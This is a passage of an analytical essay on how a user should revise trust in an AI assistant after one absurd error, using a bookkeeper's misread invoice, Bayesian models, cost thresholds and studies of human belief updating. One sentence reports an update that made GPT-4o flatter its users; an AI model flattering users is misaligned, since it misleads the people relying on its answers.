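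The bookkeeper's misreading is thus a good reason for another firm with the same assistant to test an invoice from that supplier. A firm with a different assistant has less reason to do so, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest the test would still be worth a few minutes. Neither firm can learn much from the misreading about an AI that does some other job.

### Repairs and shared human habits

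When every copy of a system shares a fault, the maker may also be able to correct them all at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each receive an invoice with a decimal comma once every 100 working days, or about ten a day in total. If they all use an assistant that misreads every such invoice, and the maker corrects it five days after the first error, it will make about 50 errors. If the firms instead use 1,000 clerks who each misread their first such invoice and learn from it, the clerks will make 1,000 errors in total.

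But the maker can't repair a fault that nobody has noticed, and shared faults can be hard to notice because the copies agree. Two offices that compared their readings would find a clerk's slip, but they would miss the assistant's error because it would have given them both $48,000. If nobody reported the fault for 100 days, the assistant would have made as many errors as the clerks. A repair that makes things worse also reaches every customer at once, as happened when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

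After a repair, the bookkeeper should therefore test the updated assistant on several invoices with commas, and on a sample of ordinary ones in case the repair broke something else.

Human errors aren't independent either. Clerks who took the same course, or who have only ever seen decimal points, may all misread 480,00 the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues' explanation of why short exams work for people depends on such shared misunderstandings. A large group of clerks could therefore be closer to the table's third row than to its first.

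Some evidence suggests that language models are more alike than people are. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's did. But creative tasks have no wrong answers, so this doesn't settle how often models make the same mistakes as one another, or how often people do.

The bookkeeper could test whether people make the same error by showing her invoice to ten clerks from different firms. If six of them also read it as $48,000, the invoice is misleading, and the assistant's error is no more alarming than theirs. If all ten read it as $480, people don't share the error, and every firm that uses the assistant needs to know about it.

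## When the costs of error justify stopping use

The bookkeeper also has to decide whether to let the assistant read tomorrow's invoices. The misreading raised the error rate she should expect from 0.50 to 0.99 percent in the counting model, and from 0.065 to 0.86 percent in the mixture model. In both models she should still expect more than 99 readings in 100 to be right. A change this small can still justify giving up the assistant completely if it raises the expected cost of errors above the benefit of using it.

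### The error rate at which unchecked use stops paying

Suppose that each reading she uses without checking saves her $2 of work, compared with typing in the total herself, and that each misreading she misses costs the firm $300. If p is the probability of a misreading, then on average

gain from using a reading unchecked = $2 − p × $300

This is positive only if

p < benefit ÷ loss = $2 ÷ $300 ≈ 0.67%

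Both models' estimates of the error rate are below this threshold before the misreading and above it afterward. An average gain of 51 cents per invoice becomes a loss of 96 cents in the counting model, and a gain of $1.81 becomes a loss of 57 cents in the mixture model. If a missed error costs only $100, the threshold is 2 percent. Neither estimate reaches it, and she would still gain more than a dollar per invoice by using the assistant without checking its work.

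| Average loss from a missed error | Threshold | Counting model | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | Use unchecked before and after the misreading | Use unchecked before and after |
| $300 | 0.67% | Use unchecked before, not after | Use unchecked before, not after |
| $500 | 0.4% | Don't use unchecked, even before | Use unchecked before, not after |
| $5,000 | 0.04% | Don't use unchecked, even before | Don't use unchecked, even before |

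In the counting model, the misreading changes the right decision only if the loss is between about $203 and $404. If the loss is smaller, she should carry on, and if it is larger, dropping her checks would have been a mistake even when the assistant had a perfect record.

The misreading can also raise her estimate of what an error costs. If that estimate goes from $100 to $300, her threshold falls from 2 percent to 0.67 percent. Someone who began with a very firm belief in a 1 percent error rate (worth 1,000 observations) would raise her estimate of the error rate only from 0.83 to 0.92 percent. But that is above the new threshold, so she should now stop using the readings unchecked.

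### Checking each reading instead

She doesn't have to choose between trusting every reading and typing every total. If a check costs 50 cents of her time and catches nine misreadings in ten, then

gain with a check = $2 − $0.50 − 0.1 × p × $300

Checking the assistant's readings is better than using them unchecked if p is above about 0.19 percent, and better than typing the totals herself if p is below 5 percent. After the misreading, both models put p well inside that range, so she should keep the assistant and check its work. In the counting model, she should have been checking all along, because her estimate before the misreading was already 0.50 percent. In the mixture model, the misreading gives her good reason to bring back checks she had reasonably dropped.

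Stopping completely makes sense only when checking uses up most of the saving. If a check costs $1.90, it leaves 10 cents per invoice to cover the errors she misses, and checking pays only while p is below 0.33 percent. Checking may cost that much for plain totals, since finding the invoice and looking at it takes nearly as long as typing the number. Checking a summary of a long contract can also use up most of the saving if the only way to check it is to read the contract.

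### A lean toward the cheaper mistake

Manufacturers make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off for burnt toast because less sensitive alarms would sometimes miss a fire. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, propose that human judgment evolved on the same principle. If one kind of mistake regularly had worse consequences than another over our evolutionary history, we should now tend to make the less serious one, even if we make more mistakes overall.

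Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, calculate when an animal should move away from something that might be a snake. In their example, sticks are nine times as common as snakes. An animal that moves away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, while one that lets a snake get too close loses up to 50. With a loss of 50, the animal does best to move away even if a stick is over five times as likely as a snake to look like what it sees. Since sticks are also nine times as common, it should move even when the chance of a snake is only about 2 percent. They call this the "smoke detector principle", a name they take from Randolph Nesse, who applied it to coughs, allergies and anxiety.

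Food aversion looks most like a user's reaction to one glaring error. A single bout of sickness after eating something can cause a strong and lasting aversion to it. Haselton and Nettle argue that this is worth the many false alarms, because losing a safe food does much less harm than eating a deadly one. They give a similar explanation for why people avoid someone who has behaved badly once. They cite an experiment by Reeder and Spores in which participants judged a person who stole from a charity fund to be immoral whether or not the person's date had encouraged the theft. When the person gave money instead, participants gave less credit if the date had encouraged the donation.

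Unequal costs might explain the bookkeeper's alarm. She loses $2 an invoice if she wrongly gives up a good assistant, but about 150 times as much if she wrongly relies on a bad reading.

### Cautious action without a distorted belief

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that unequal costs are a reason to act cautiously, which doesn't require a false belief. They compare the problem to running a winnower, a machine that blows chaff away from wheat. If losing wheat costs more than keeping chaff, the operator should turn down the blower, and he can do so while knowing exactly how much of each he has.

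In their model, a person should take a precaution whenever

probability of the costly situation > 1 ÷ (1 + z)

where z is how many times more costly it is to omit a precaution that was needed than to take one that wasn't. For the bookkeeper, typing in a total that the assistant would have read correctly wastes $2. Using a misreading leaves her $298 worse off, because she loses $300 but saves $2 of work. So z is 149, and the formula gives 1/150, the same 0.67 percent as before. She can reach that threshold with an accurate estimate.

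The threshold falls sharply as one mistake becomes worse than the other, from 50 percent when they are equally bad to 20 percent when one is four times as bad and 10 percent when it is nine times as bad. People can therefore be very cautious without having exaggerated fears.

An exaggerated estimate of the error rate can lead to the wrong decision because it counts the cost twice. Suppose a missed error costs $100, so the threshold is 2 percent. The bookkeeper should expect an error rate of about 1 percent and keep using the assistant. If she raises her estimate to 3 percent because an error would be expensive, when the threshold already includes that expense, she will stop and lose about a dollar per invoice.

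Haselton and Nettle give some grounds for this objection by defining adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, a bookkeeper who types in the next total by hand counts as believing that the assistant would misread it, even though she thinks a misreading is very unlikely.

McKay and Efferson think error management theory makes a new and interesting claim if something prevents people from forming accurate beliefs, such as the amount of brain circuitry this would require. If we are bound to misjudge when an approaching object will arrive, it is better to expect it too early than too late. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) develop this argument. They accept that a pedestrian could stay safe by estimating the danger accurately and always looking before crossing. But we often lack the information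 for such estimates or can't process it fast enough. A built-in bias may also have used less energy, or been easier to evolve from the brains our ancestors already had.

These replies are more convincing for an animal that must decide in a moment whether to jump than for a bookkeeper with 201 recorded results and a calculator. An inherited bias would also reflect the costs our ancestors faced, and it could not adjust for the difference between a $100 error and a $300 one.

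### Evidence about machines

There is little evidence that error management explains distrust of automation. Haselton and Buss tested the theory on how men and women judge each other's intentions. In the first of their two studies, with 217 students, women rated men as more reluctant to commit than men did. Johnson and colleagues list 17 works that use similar reasoning, on subjects from belief in God to international relations, and none is about trust in machines. Haselton and Nettle cite a finding that suggests such biases may not extend to technology. People overestimated how often electric shocks accompanied pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of damaged electrical outlets.

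We also can't infer that people hold a distorted belief just because they stop using a machine. McKay and Efferson show that someone may become more cautious because she thinks the costly situation is more likely, thinks it would be more costly, or is more convinced that the costs are unequal. The bookkeeper might stop using the assistant for any or all of these reasons.

To test whether the cost of an error distorts people's beliefs about how often an AI errs, an experimenter could show everyone the same record of successes and errors, tell some participants that an error would cost them much more, and pay everyone for an accurate estimate of the error rate. Higher estimates from the people facing the larger loss would be evidence of distortion.

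### When the costs favor trust

The same reasoning can favor continued use even after a ridiculous error. Haselton and Nettle contrast "better safe than sorry" with "nothing ventured, nothing gained", and the second is better advice when a failed attempt does little harm and a success brings a large benefit.

Suppose the bookkeeper has a second AI tool that warns her when a supplier may have billed the firm twice. Checking a warning costs her $1, and each real duplicate she finds saves $480, so checking is worthwhile if more than one warning in 480 is right. If the tool once flags a birthday card as a duplicate invoice, she may reasonably think less of its abilities, but she would be foolish to switch it off for that reason alone. Here the AI is like the smoke alarm, because its false alarms cost little compared with a missed duplicate.

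Missed errors and false alarms therefore need separate thresholds, even within the same product. A user who asks only whether she can still "trust the AI" may be as cautious about suggestions she could easily ignore as she should be about payments.

### When it pays to go on after a failure

The threshold so far is based only on the next invoice. But using the assistant also gives the bookkeeper evidence about its reliability, so continuing for a while can be worthwhile even at an expected loss. Keller and Rady (2015) analyze this choice in *Breakdowns* for a machine that is either good or bad. A good machine costs less to run than a safe alternative, while a bad one breaks down so often that it costs more. Users become more pessimistic after each breakdown and slightly more optimistic after each period without one.

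Their example is the lithium-ion battery, which is lighter than the older nickel-cadmium battery. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

If a good machine never breaks down, users should switch permanently to the safe alternative after a single breakdown. If good machines also break down occasionally, users may be optimistic enough after a breakdown to carry on. Someone who looks ahead should tolerate more doubt than someone who considers only the immediate consequences. She can stop after the next breakdown, but if she stops now, she loses all the future benefits of a machine that may be good.

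In the mixture model, after the misreading, there is an 85.4 percent chance that the assistant is flawed and misreads one total in 100, and a 14.6 percent chance that it is sound and misreads one in 10,000. Suppose each error costs $300, and the bookkeeper plans to use the assistant unchecked until its next error and then stop for good. If it is flawed, she loses an average of $1 per invoice but will probably discover the flaw fairly soon. If it is sound, she gains an average of $1.97 per invoice and will probably keep using it until the job ends.

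| Invoices she expects to have left | Total gain if the assistant is flawed | Total gain if it is sound | Average, weighted by the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −$91 | +$1,791 | +$184 |
| 50 | −$34 | +$98 | −$14 |

She should continue if about 1,000 invoices remain, even though she expects to lose 57 cents on the next one. If only about 50 remain, she should stop, because that is too few for her to benefit if the assistant turns out to be sound. A second misreading soon after the first would raise the probability of a flaw to 99.8 percent, and she should then stop in either case.

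This argument for continuing to use the assistant depends on two conditions. First, she must find out about each error promptly. If the next misreading stayed hidden for several hundred invoices, a flawed assistant could make more errors in the meantime, and the expected loss would be much larger. Second, using the readings unchecked must be the only practical way to learn how reliable the assistant is. If she can easily compare its readings with the originals, she can get the same evidence without risking $300.

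In Keller and Rady's model, several users each have a machine, the machines are either all good or all bad, and everyone sees every breakdown. Firms that use copies of one AI assistant are in much the same position if they share their results. Users in such a group keep experimenting at levels of doubt that would make a lone user stop. One reason is that if a user's machine runs without a breakdown, the others become more willing to use theirs, and she learns from their experience too.

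### Beliefs that nothing corrects

For a lone user, Keller and Rady's equation also shows what happens to belief after a stop. If q is the probability that the machine is bad, then in any short period without a breakdown

fall in q = amount of use × difference between the two failure rates × q × (1 − q) × length of the period

If she stops using the machine entirely, she learns nothing more about it, so q stays the same however long she waits.

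Stopping use can produce a lasting bias even among people who reason well. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. They suggest that people and organizations may look averse to risk or change because of how they learn from experience, even if they have no such trait. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people who overrate something keep using it and discover their mistake, while people who underrate it avoid it and so don't learn that they were wrong.

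Suppose 1,000 firms each have an assistant that has read 200 invoices correctly but has a true error rate of 0.5 percent. Each invoice it reads saves $2 and each error loses $300, so every firm would gain on average by using its assistant unchecked. Each firm estimates the error rate with the counting model and stops for good if the estimate rises above 0.67 percent. An error on any of the next 97 invoices would raise it above that level, and about 385 of the firms will have one. Because those firms stop using their assistants, their estimates will stay between 0.67 and 0.99 percent, above the true rate. If the assistants were instead much worse than the firms thought, firms that kept using them would soon find out.

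None of the 385 firms reasoned incorrectly. In the counting model with a uniform prior, one error in 201 readings leaves a 39 percent chance that the true error rate is below the 0.67 percent threshold. So users who correctly decide to stop will often give up an assistant that was good enough. Denrell shows that most learners who follow Bayes' rule also underestimate the option they are learning about. In the bookkeeper's case, about 59 percent of assistants with this record would err less often than the 0.99 percent she should expect, because a minority that err much more often raise the average. Denrell also finds that the bias remains if people use the option less instead of avoiding it completely.

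A person can work with a machine every day and still not learn how good it is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a decision-maker, such as a doctor, who gets a machine's advice on whether to perform a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she performs the biopsy; otherwise, her belief about the machine doesn't change.

If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor overrules it, she never finds out whether it had spotted something she missed, whereas she does find out if she performs a biopsy against its advice. She therefore gets no evidence about the cases in which the machine might have corrected her excessive doubt. De Véricourt and Gurkan identify conditions under which she never makes up her mind about the machine and keeps overruling it regularly without ever ignoring it completely. Selective feedback can also lead to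 too much trust, since under some conditions she may come to believe that the machine is better than she is when it isn't.

In Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, de Véricourt says that people usually blame such overruling on an intrinsic mistrust of machines, but that a failure to learn may also be responsible. His model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in hospitals or offices.

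The bookkeeper can check the assistant more easily than the doctor can because the correct total is printed on the invoice. If she types in the totals herself but leaves the assistant running, she can compare the two and keep learning how reliable it is without paying anyone based on its readings. She would lose this evidence if she cancelled the subscription.

Suppose she cancels because she believes the assistant misreads 5 percent of totals, while a colleague at another firm with the same record cancels because he believes it misreads 0.99 percent. If a missed error costs $300 and checking costs nearly as much as typing, they may both be right to stop. Later, both firms' banks start holding unusual payments, which cuts the average loss to $100 and raises the threshold for stopping to 2 percent. He starts using the assistant again and gains about a dollar per invoice, but she doesn't, because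 she still believes the error rate is 5 percent and has seen no readings since she stopped that could change her mind.

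## How people's reactions compare with the Bayesian benchmark

Under both the counting model and the mixture model, the bookkeeper would be overreacting if she now expected 5 percent of totals to be wrong. To judge a real user this way, we need to know what she saw, what she expected beforehand and how firmly. Most studies of lost trust leave out at least one of these. In the most direct comparison, people on average changed their beliefs too little.

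### Updates of about half the Bayesian size

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* compares people's reactions with the Bayesian benchmark. In the study, 240 American participants used a simulated AI assistant for ten rounds each of checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on trips and 90 percent on pictures, and placed the errors at random. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one. They then estimated the chance that the AI would be right in the next round.

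To calculate how far a person's estimate should move, the researchers had to know how firmly she held it. Before each job, they asked what she would expect of the AI if its next answer were right, and what she would expect if it were wrong. Suppose she starts at 70 percent and says she would go up to 73 or down to 63. In the counting model, a belief moves by those amounts if it carries the weight of nine observations. The researchers could then work out what she should believe after every later round.

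When the benchmark moved by 10 points, participants moved by about 5 (a slope of 0.52). The result was nearly the same when the researchers accepted more of the hypothetical answers, or filled in unusable ones with a prior worth 5, 10 or 20 observations. This is conservatism, which psychologists found in the 1960s when people drew conclusions from bags of poker chips.

The true shortfall may be smaller than half. The benchmark is calculated from people's answers to hypothetical questions, which are imprecise, and random error in the benchmark lowers the measured slope. The strictest analysis also used fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds, partly because many of the answers to the hypothetical questions made no sense in the model.

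The single slope covers both the AI's successes and its failures, so it doesn't show how people reacted to failures alone. The benchmark also treats all errors alike, so a participant who reasonably took one absurd answer as a sign of a deeper flaw would count as over-reacting.

### Whether carrying a belief to a new job is a mistake

Participants also carried their beliefs from one job to the next. A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher than another's at the end of one job typically began the next job 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers call this a departure from rationality because they think a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated job.

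That standard is too strict when the same AI does both jobs. Some AI systems are better than others at most things, so an AI's accuracy on one job is some evidence about its accuracy on another. If accuracy varies about equally on both jobs, an ideal observer should expect roughly

accuracy on the new job = average for such systems + correlation × (estimate for the old job − average for such systems)

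With a correlation of 0.3, a 10-point higher estimate for the old job should raise the estimate for the new one by 3 points. In this experiment, the AI's accuracy on one job was unrelated to its accuracy on the others, but participants could not have known that.

Much of the 3 to 4 points may not be carry-over, because people who are more optimistic about AI in general will start and finish every job with higher estimates. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began each job about 8 points higher. When the researchers compared each participant only with herself, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points in 10, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. But that comparison probably understates the carry-over, because someone who starts her second job with an unusually high estimate tends to finish it with a high estimate too, and then to start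 the third job lower than she started the second.

The random order of the jobs gives better evidence. When the AI had been 10 points more accurate on the previous job, participants began the next one 0.9 points higher. Someone who had just watched it get 90 percent right therefore started about 5 points above someone who had watched it get 30 percent right. An ideal observer whose prior was worth nine observations would move her estimate for the old job by about 5 points for every 10-point difference in the accuracy she saw over ten rounds. A correlation of only about 0.17 between the AI's accuracy on different jobs would justify the 0.9 points. So the carry-over caused by the AI's performance looks too small to call an error, and the bookkeeper may reasonably expect slightly more mistakes on purchase orders after the misread invoice.

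### When the AI says how sure it is

An error can be more or less informative depending on how confident the AI was. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, then an AI's answer about which color had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they were correct. There were equal numbers of each color, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its stated confidence was too high for one group and too low for another.

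Over 50 rounds, participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 87 percent with the overconfident AI and from 62 to 88 percent with the underconfident one. An ideal observer would have reached about 97 percent.

Li and Steyvers then fitted a learning model to these judgments. It gives each person a baseline level of trust, separate from how much weight she puts on the AI's stated confidence. After each round,

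change in baseline trust = learning rate × (outcome − probability she gave the AI of being right)

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate was 0.46 after its errors and 0.29 after its successes. With the underconfident AI, the rates were 0.14 and 0.51.

Suppose someone gives the AI an 80 percent chance of being right. An error is then four times as far from her expectation as a success. An ideal observer of a constant error rate would also change their estimate of the AI's accuracy four times as much after an error as after a success. With the learning rates for the overconfident AI, an error changes her baseline trust about six times as much as a success does, while with those for the underconfident AI, the two change it about equally.

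People therefore don't have a fixed tendency to react more strongly to errors. They seem to learn most from outcomes that show the AI's stated confidence is wrong, such as confident errors from an overconfident AI. These learning rates come from a model fitted to people's choices, so they don't show that six to one was the right ratio.

If the bookkeeper's assistant had marked its $48,000 reading "99 percent sure", the error would also have been evidence that it overstates its confidence. An assistant whose stated confidence is accurate gets one in 100 such readings wrong. If one that exaggerates gets one in ten wrong, it is ten times as likely to make such an error. She should then be less willing to skip a check just because the assistant seems sure.

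Some assumptions are harder to unlearn. For another group in the same experiment, the AI was probably wrong when its confidence was high. In the last 20 rounds, 44 percent of that group were still right at most 60 percent of the time, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other groups.

Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, found that people can also learn what kind of source they are dealing with. Participants read endorsements of two policies from fictional news stations. Some stations were helpful, some random, some consistently misleading and some biased toward one side. Participants first assumed that the stations were helpful, then learned broadly as a Bayesian would, though they struggled to detect bias when the feedback was unreliable. The researchers' model had nine adjustable parameters, including some that allowed for forgetting or for faster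 learning in one direction. Its fit therefore shows that people learned in a roughly Bayesian way, but not that they changed their beliefs by the right amount.

### Evidence that contradicts a firm belief

Most users don't know how often an AI's answers are right, so there is no single correct update to compare theirs with. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where the DGP, or data-generating process, is the way the AI arrives at its advice. They asked 377 people to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's assessment, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimates. Participants judged 160 photographs without finding out who was right.

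The AI was right about 76 percent of the time. The researchers told half the participants this and how often it was right about each age group, but the information hardly changed how they revised.

Although these beliefs were about a person's age rather than the AI's reliability, the results still bear on how people react when evidence contradicts something they were nearly sure of. The table compares participants' average estimates with the estimates Bayes' rule gives, using the AI's actual success rates and treating its advice as independent of what participants saw in the photograph. In the middle two rows, the starting estimates are the midpoints of the ranges for which the researchers give an average change.

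| Estimate that the person is over 21 | AI's advice | After Bayes' rule | Participants' revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% |
| 45% | Over 21 | 69% | 53% |
| 55% | Under 21 | 23% | 47% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% |

By this standard, people who were nearly certain changed their beliefs much too much, while people who were unsure changed theirs much too little. The bookkeeper was nearly certain that her assistant was reliable, so if beliefs about reliability follow the same pattern, she may overreact even though the average user underreacts.

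However, the over-reaction may have made people more accurate. Participants' first estimates were on the right side of 50 percent only 62 percent of the time, so many who said 2 or 98 percent had no good reason to be that sure. Similarly, if the bookkeeper had been surer of her assistant than 200 checks could justify, losing more trust than her starting point warranted could still bring her closer to the truth.

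Kovach and colleagues also looked for a lasting reaction to advice that seemed obviously wrong. They picked out 3,122 cases in which a person who had followed the AI's advice at least once before was at least 90 percent sure, the AI disagreed, and the person changed their estimate by no more than 5 points. On the next photograph, people changed their estimates 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent in other cases.

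Most of this apparent collapse in the AI's influence reflects differences between participants. People who seldom revise their estimates will often dismiss the AI's advice on one photograph and ignore it on the next. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, between rounds and in the current estimate and advice, the drop was only 0.7 percentage points and not statistically significant. Another measure, how far people moved toward the AI's advice, did show a statistically significant drop, but it was also only 0.7 points. Participants never learned whether the AI had been wrong, and they didn't rate its accuracy until the end, so the experiment is weak evidence either way about beliefs after a confirmed error.

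### When people over-react and when they under-react

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, explain why the same person might over-react in one setting and under-react in another. In their experiments, a computer drew balls from a mostly red bin, but before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew how different the bins were and how likely a switch was, and after each ball they estimated the probability that a switch had happened.

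Suppose the first ball is blue. If the red bin is 60 percent red, the blue bin is 60 percent blue, and there is a 2 percent chance of a switch from the red bin to the blue bin before each draw, the probability that a switch has happened is 3 percent. If the bins are 90 percent red and 90 percent blue, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 10 percent, that probability is 50 percent. Someone who answers 20 percent both times has over-reacted in the first setting and under-reacted in the second.

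Massey and Wu found this pattern in three experiments and called it system neglect. People react mainly to the signal in front of them and give too little weight to how reliable such signals are and how often things change. Over-reaction was most common in stable settings with unreliable signals, and under-reaction in unstable settings with reliable ones. *Demand forecasting behavior* (2011) similarly reports that forecasters over-reacted to their errors in relatively stable settings and under-reacted in relatively unstable ones. Their misjudgments did more damage in the stable settings.

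The bookkeeper faces the same problem when she wonders whether an update has made her assistant worse. In the earlier change-point example, the correct probability ranged from 2 to 70 percent, depending on how often bad updates arrive. If she settles on 30 percent without considering that rate, she may be over-reacting or under-reacting.

Whether people overreact or underreact also depends on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People reacted too much to signals that were right less than about 64 percent of the time, and too little to more accurate ones. They treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. The researchers found a similar pattern in sports betting and stock-index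 options.

Many earlier experiments found only under-reaction. Augenblick and colleagues report that a survey of more than 500 versions of such experiments includes none with a signal that was right less than 60 percent of the time. The AI experiment with the three jobs also involved fairly strong evidence, since an error is seven times as likely from an AI that is right 30 percent of the time as from one that is right 90 percent.

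If we measure a signal's strength by the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, their results fit the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × (actual strength)^0.76

The table applies this to the first Bayesian example, in which the bookkeeper thought a flaw was 2 percent likely before the misreading. It is an extrapolation, because participants in the experiment started from 50 percent.

| Likelihood ratio of the error | Ratio as people would treat it | Chance of a flaw by Bayes' rule | Chance of a flaw as people would judge it |
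|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 5.2 | 17% | 10% |
| 50 | 12 | 51% | 20% |

People overreact to weak evidence, but they still change their beliefs only a little in response to it. This kind of overreaction therefore can't explain a collapse in confidence after an error that gives little evidence about the system.

Someone who updates conservatively can still end up far too pessimistic if she misjudges the likelihood ratio. The participants knew how strong each signal was, but the bookkeeper has to guess. Suppose the true ratio is 2, but she thinks it is 50 because a competent clerk would almost never make such a mistake. Even if she then reacts as cautiously as people do to strong evidence, she will put the chance of a flaw at 20 percent when it should be about 4 percent.

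### How average caution fits with sudden collapse

Reports that people abandon an AI after one mistake are often based on people's choices or ratings rather than their estimates of its accuracy. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites Dietvorst and colleagues for the claim that a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayesian updating would. But Dietvorst's team mainly observed bets and did not calculate a Bayesian benchmark. When two options look about equally good, a small change in belief can reverse a bet.

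Some measures are even further from a stated belief. Wohlschlegel, Jaki and colleagues (2026), in *I Drift Away Therefore I Am In Decisional Conflict*, tracked the mouse movements of 50 people over 900 decisions. People responded more slowly and their mouse paths diverged more when they relied on human advice, and the opposite was true when they relied on algorithmic advice. The researchers read the more divergent paths as signs that people were updating their beliefs more, and suggest that this asymmetry could produce algorithm aversion. But a divergent path could also come from hesitation between two answers, and it doesn't show how accurate someone thinks her adviser is or whether she has changed that belief too much.

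Averages can also hide large reactions. In the experiment with the photographs, people left their estimates unchanged in about 79 percent of rounds, so the average change over all rounds was only 8 points. When they changed an estimate, the average change was 36 points. In the experiment with the three jobs, each participant saw 12 errors among 30 answers, so someone whose trust fell twice as far as it should have after the first error, then barely moved after most of the later answers, could still look conservative overall.

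None of these experiments tested an error much like the $48,000 misreading. Misjudging a sentence isn't absurd, and people watching equal numbers of dots couldn't see that the AI's answer was silly. The experiment with useless answers about car seats included strange errors, but it had no calculation of how far people's estimates should have fallen.

People can also seem to over-react to an error because they gave too little weight to the long run of successes before it. Massey and Wu describe work by Griffin and Tversky in which people judged whether a coin favored heads or tails. People found 4 heads in 5 tosses more convincing than 32 in 60, although the longer run is stronger evidence, because they paid too little attention to the number of tosses.

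Suppose the bookkeeper weighs the 200 correct readings as if there had been only 50. With a uniform prior, her expected error rate rises from 1.9 percent before the misreading to 3.8 percent after it, while the ideal observer's rises from 0.50 to 0.99 percent. Her estimate rises almost four times as much as it should, even though she gives the misreading the right weight, because she learned too little from the 200 invoices before it.

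## Telling the effect of vividness from the effect of evidence

If the bookkeeper now expects far too many misreadings, she may have misjudged what the $48,000 error shows about the assistant, or the error may simply keep coming to mind. We can't tell which from the size of her reaction, because an absurd error can be both easy to remember and good evidence of a fault. The case for bias rests largely on older experiments in which people judged frequencies and probabilities, and these experiments also suggest how to separate the two explanations.

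### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their studies, people heard a recorded list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

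In another study, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

A user who has read one absurd AI answer among many dull correct ones is therefore likely to overestimate how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper can recall the $48,000 error and only ten of the 200 correct readings. If she went by those memories alone, she would put the error rate at one in 11, or about 9 percent, although her records show one in 201.

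Tversky and Kahneman don't claim that people always judge this way, or that it usually misleads them. Common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. Tversky and Kahneman also cite experiments in which people watched long series of events, such as colored lights coming on, and judged quite accurately how often each kind had occurred. Someone who has read hundreds of similar AI answers may have the same rough sense of how often they are wrong, and the bookkeeper can check her records.

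### Ignoring the record

People can also go wrong by judging a case by what it resembles. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1982 collection edited by Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky, gives the example of Steve, who resembles the stereotype of a librarian. Farmers far outnumber librarians, so Steve may well be a farmer, but people who judge by resemblance will ignore the difference in numbers because it doesn't affect how much he resembles a librarian.

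Kahneman and Tversky tested this by giving people short personality sketches of engineers and lawyers and varying how many of each were in the group. These proportions had little effect on people's answers, though they should have had a large one. If a group has 70 engineers and 30 lawyers in one version and the reverse in another, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the first.

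An absurd answer resembles the work of a bad AI, so the same habit of neglecting base rates would lead people to ignore the AI's record. Suppose one reader learns that an AI got 10 out of 10,000 comparable questions wrong, another learns that it got 500 wrong, and both then see the same absurd answer. Under the counting model with a uniform prior, the first should now expect an error rate of about 0.12 percent and the second about 5.0 percent. Neither is much higher than before the absurd answer, because one more error adds little to a record that long. If the readers neglect the base rate, their estimates will be similar to each other despite the different records.

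Participants can reasonably ignore a stated track record, though. The AI's maker may have based it on easy questions, or the absurd answer may suggest that the record covers a different kind of task. A fair test would need a record that participants believed and that clearly applied to the questions in the study.

### An extreme impression from a small sample

Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarizes work with Dale Griffin on a more general error. People pay too much attention to how extreme evidence is (its strength) and too little to how much of it there is or how credible it is (its weight). In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength and the writer's credibility is weight. As a result, people are overconfident when a small sample looks extreme and underconfident when a large sample looks moderate.

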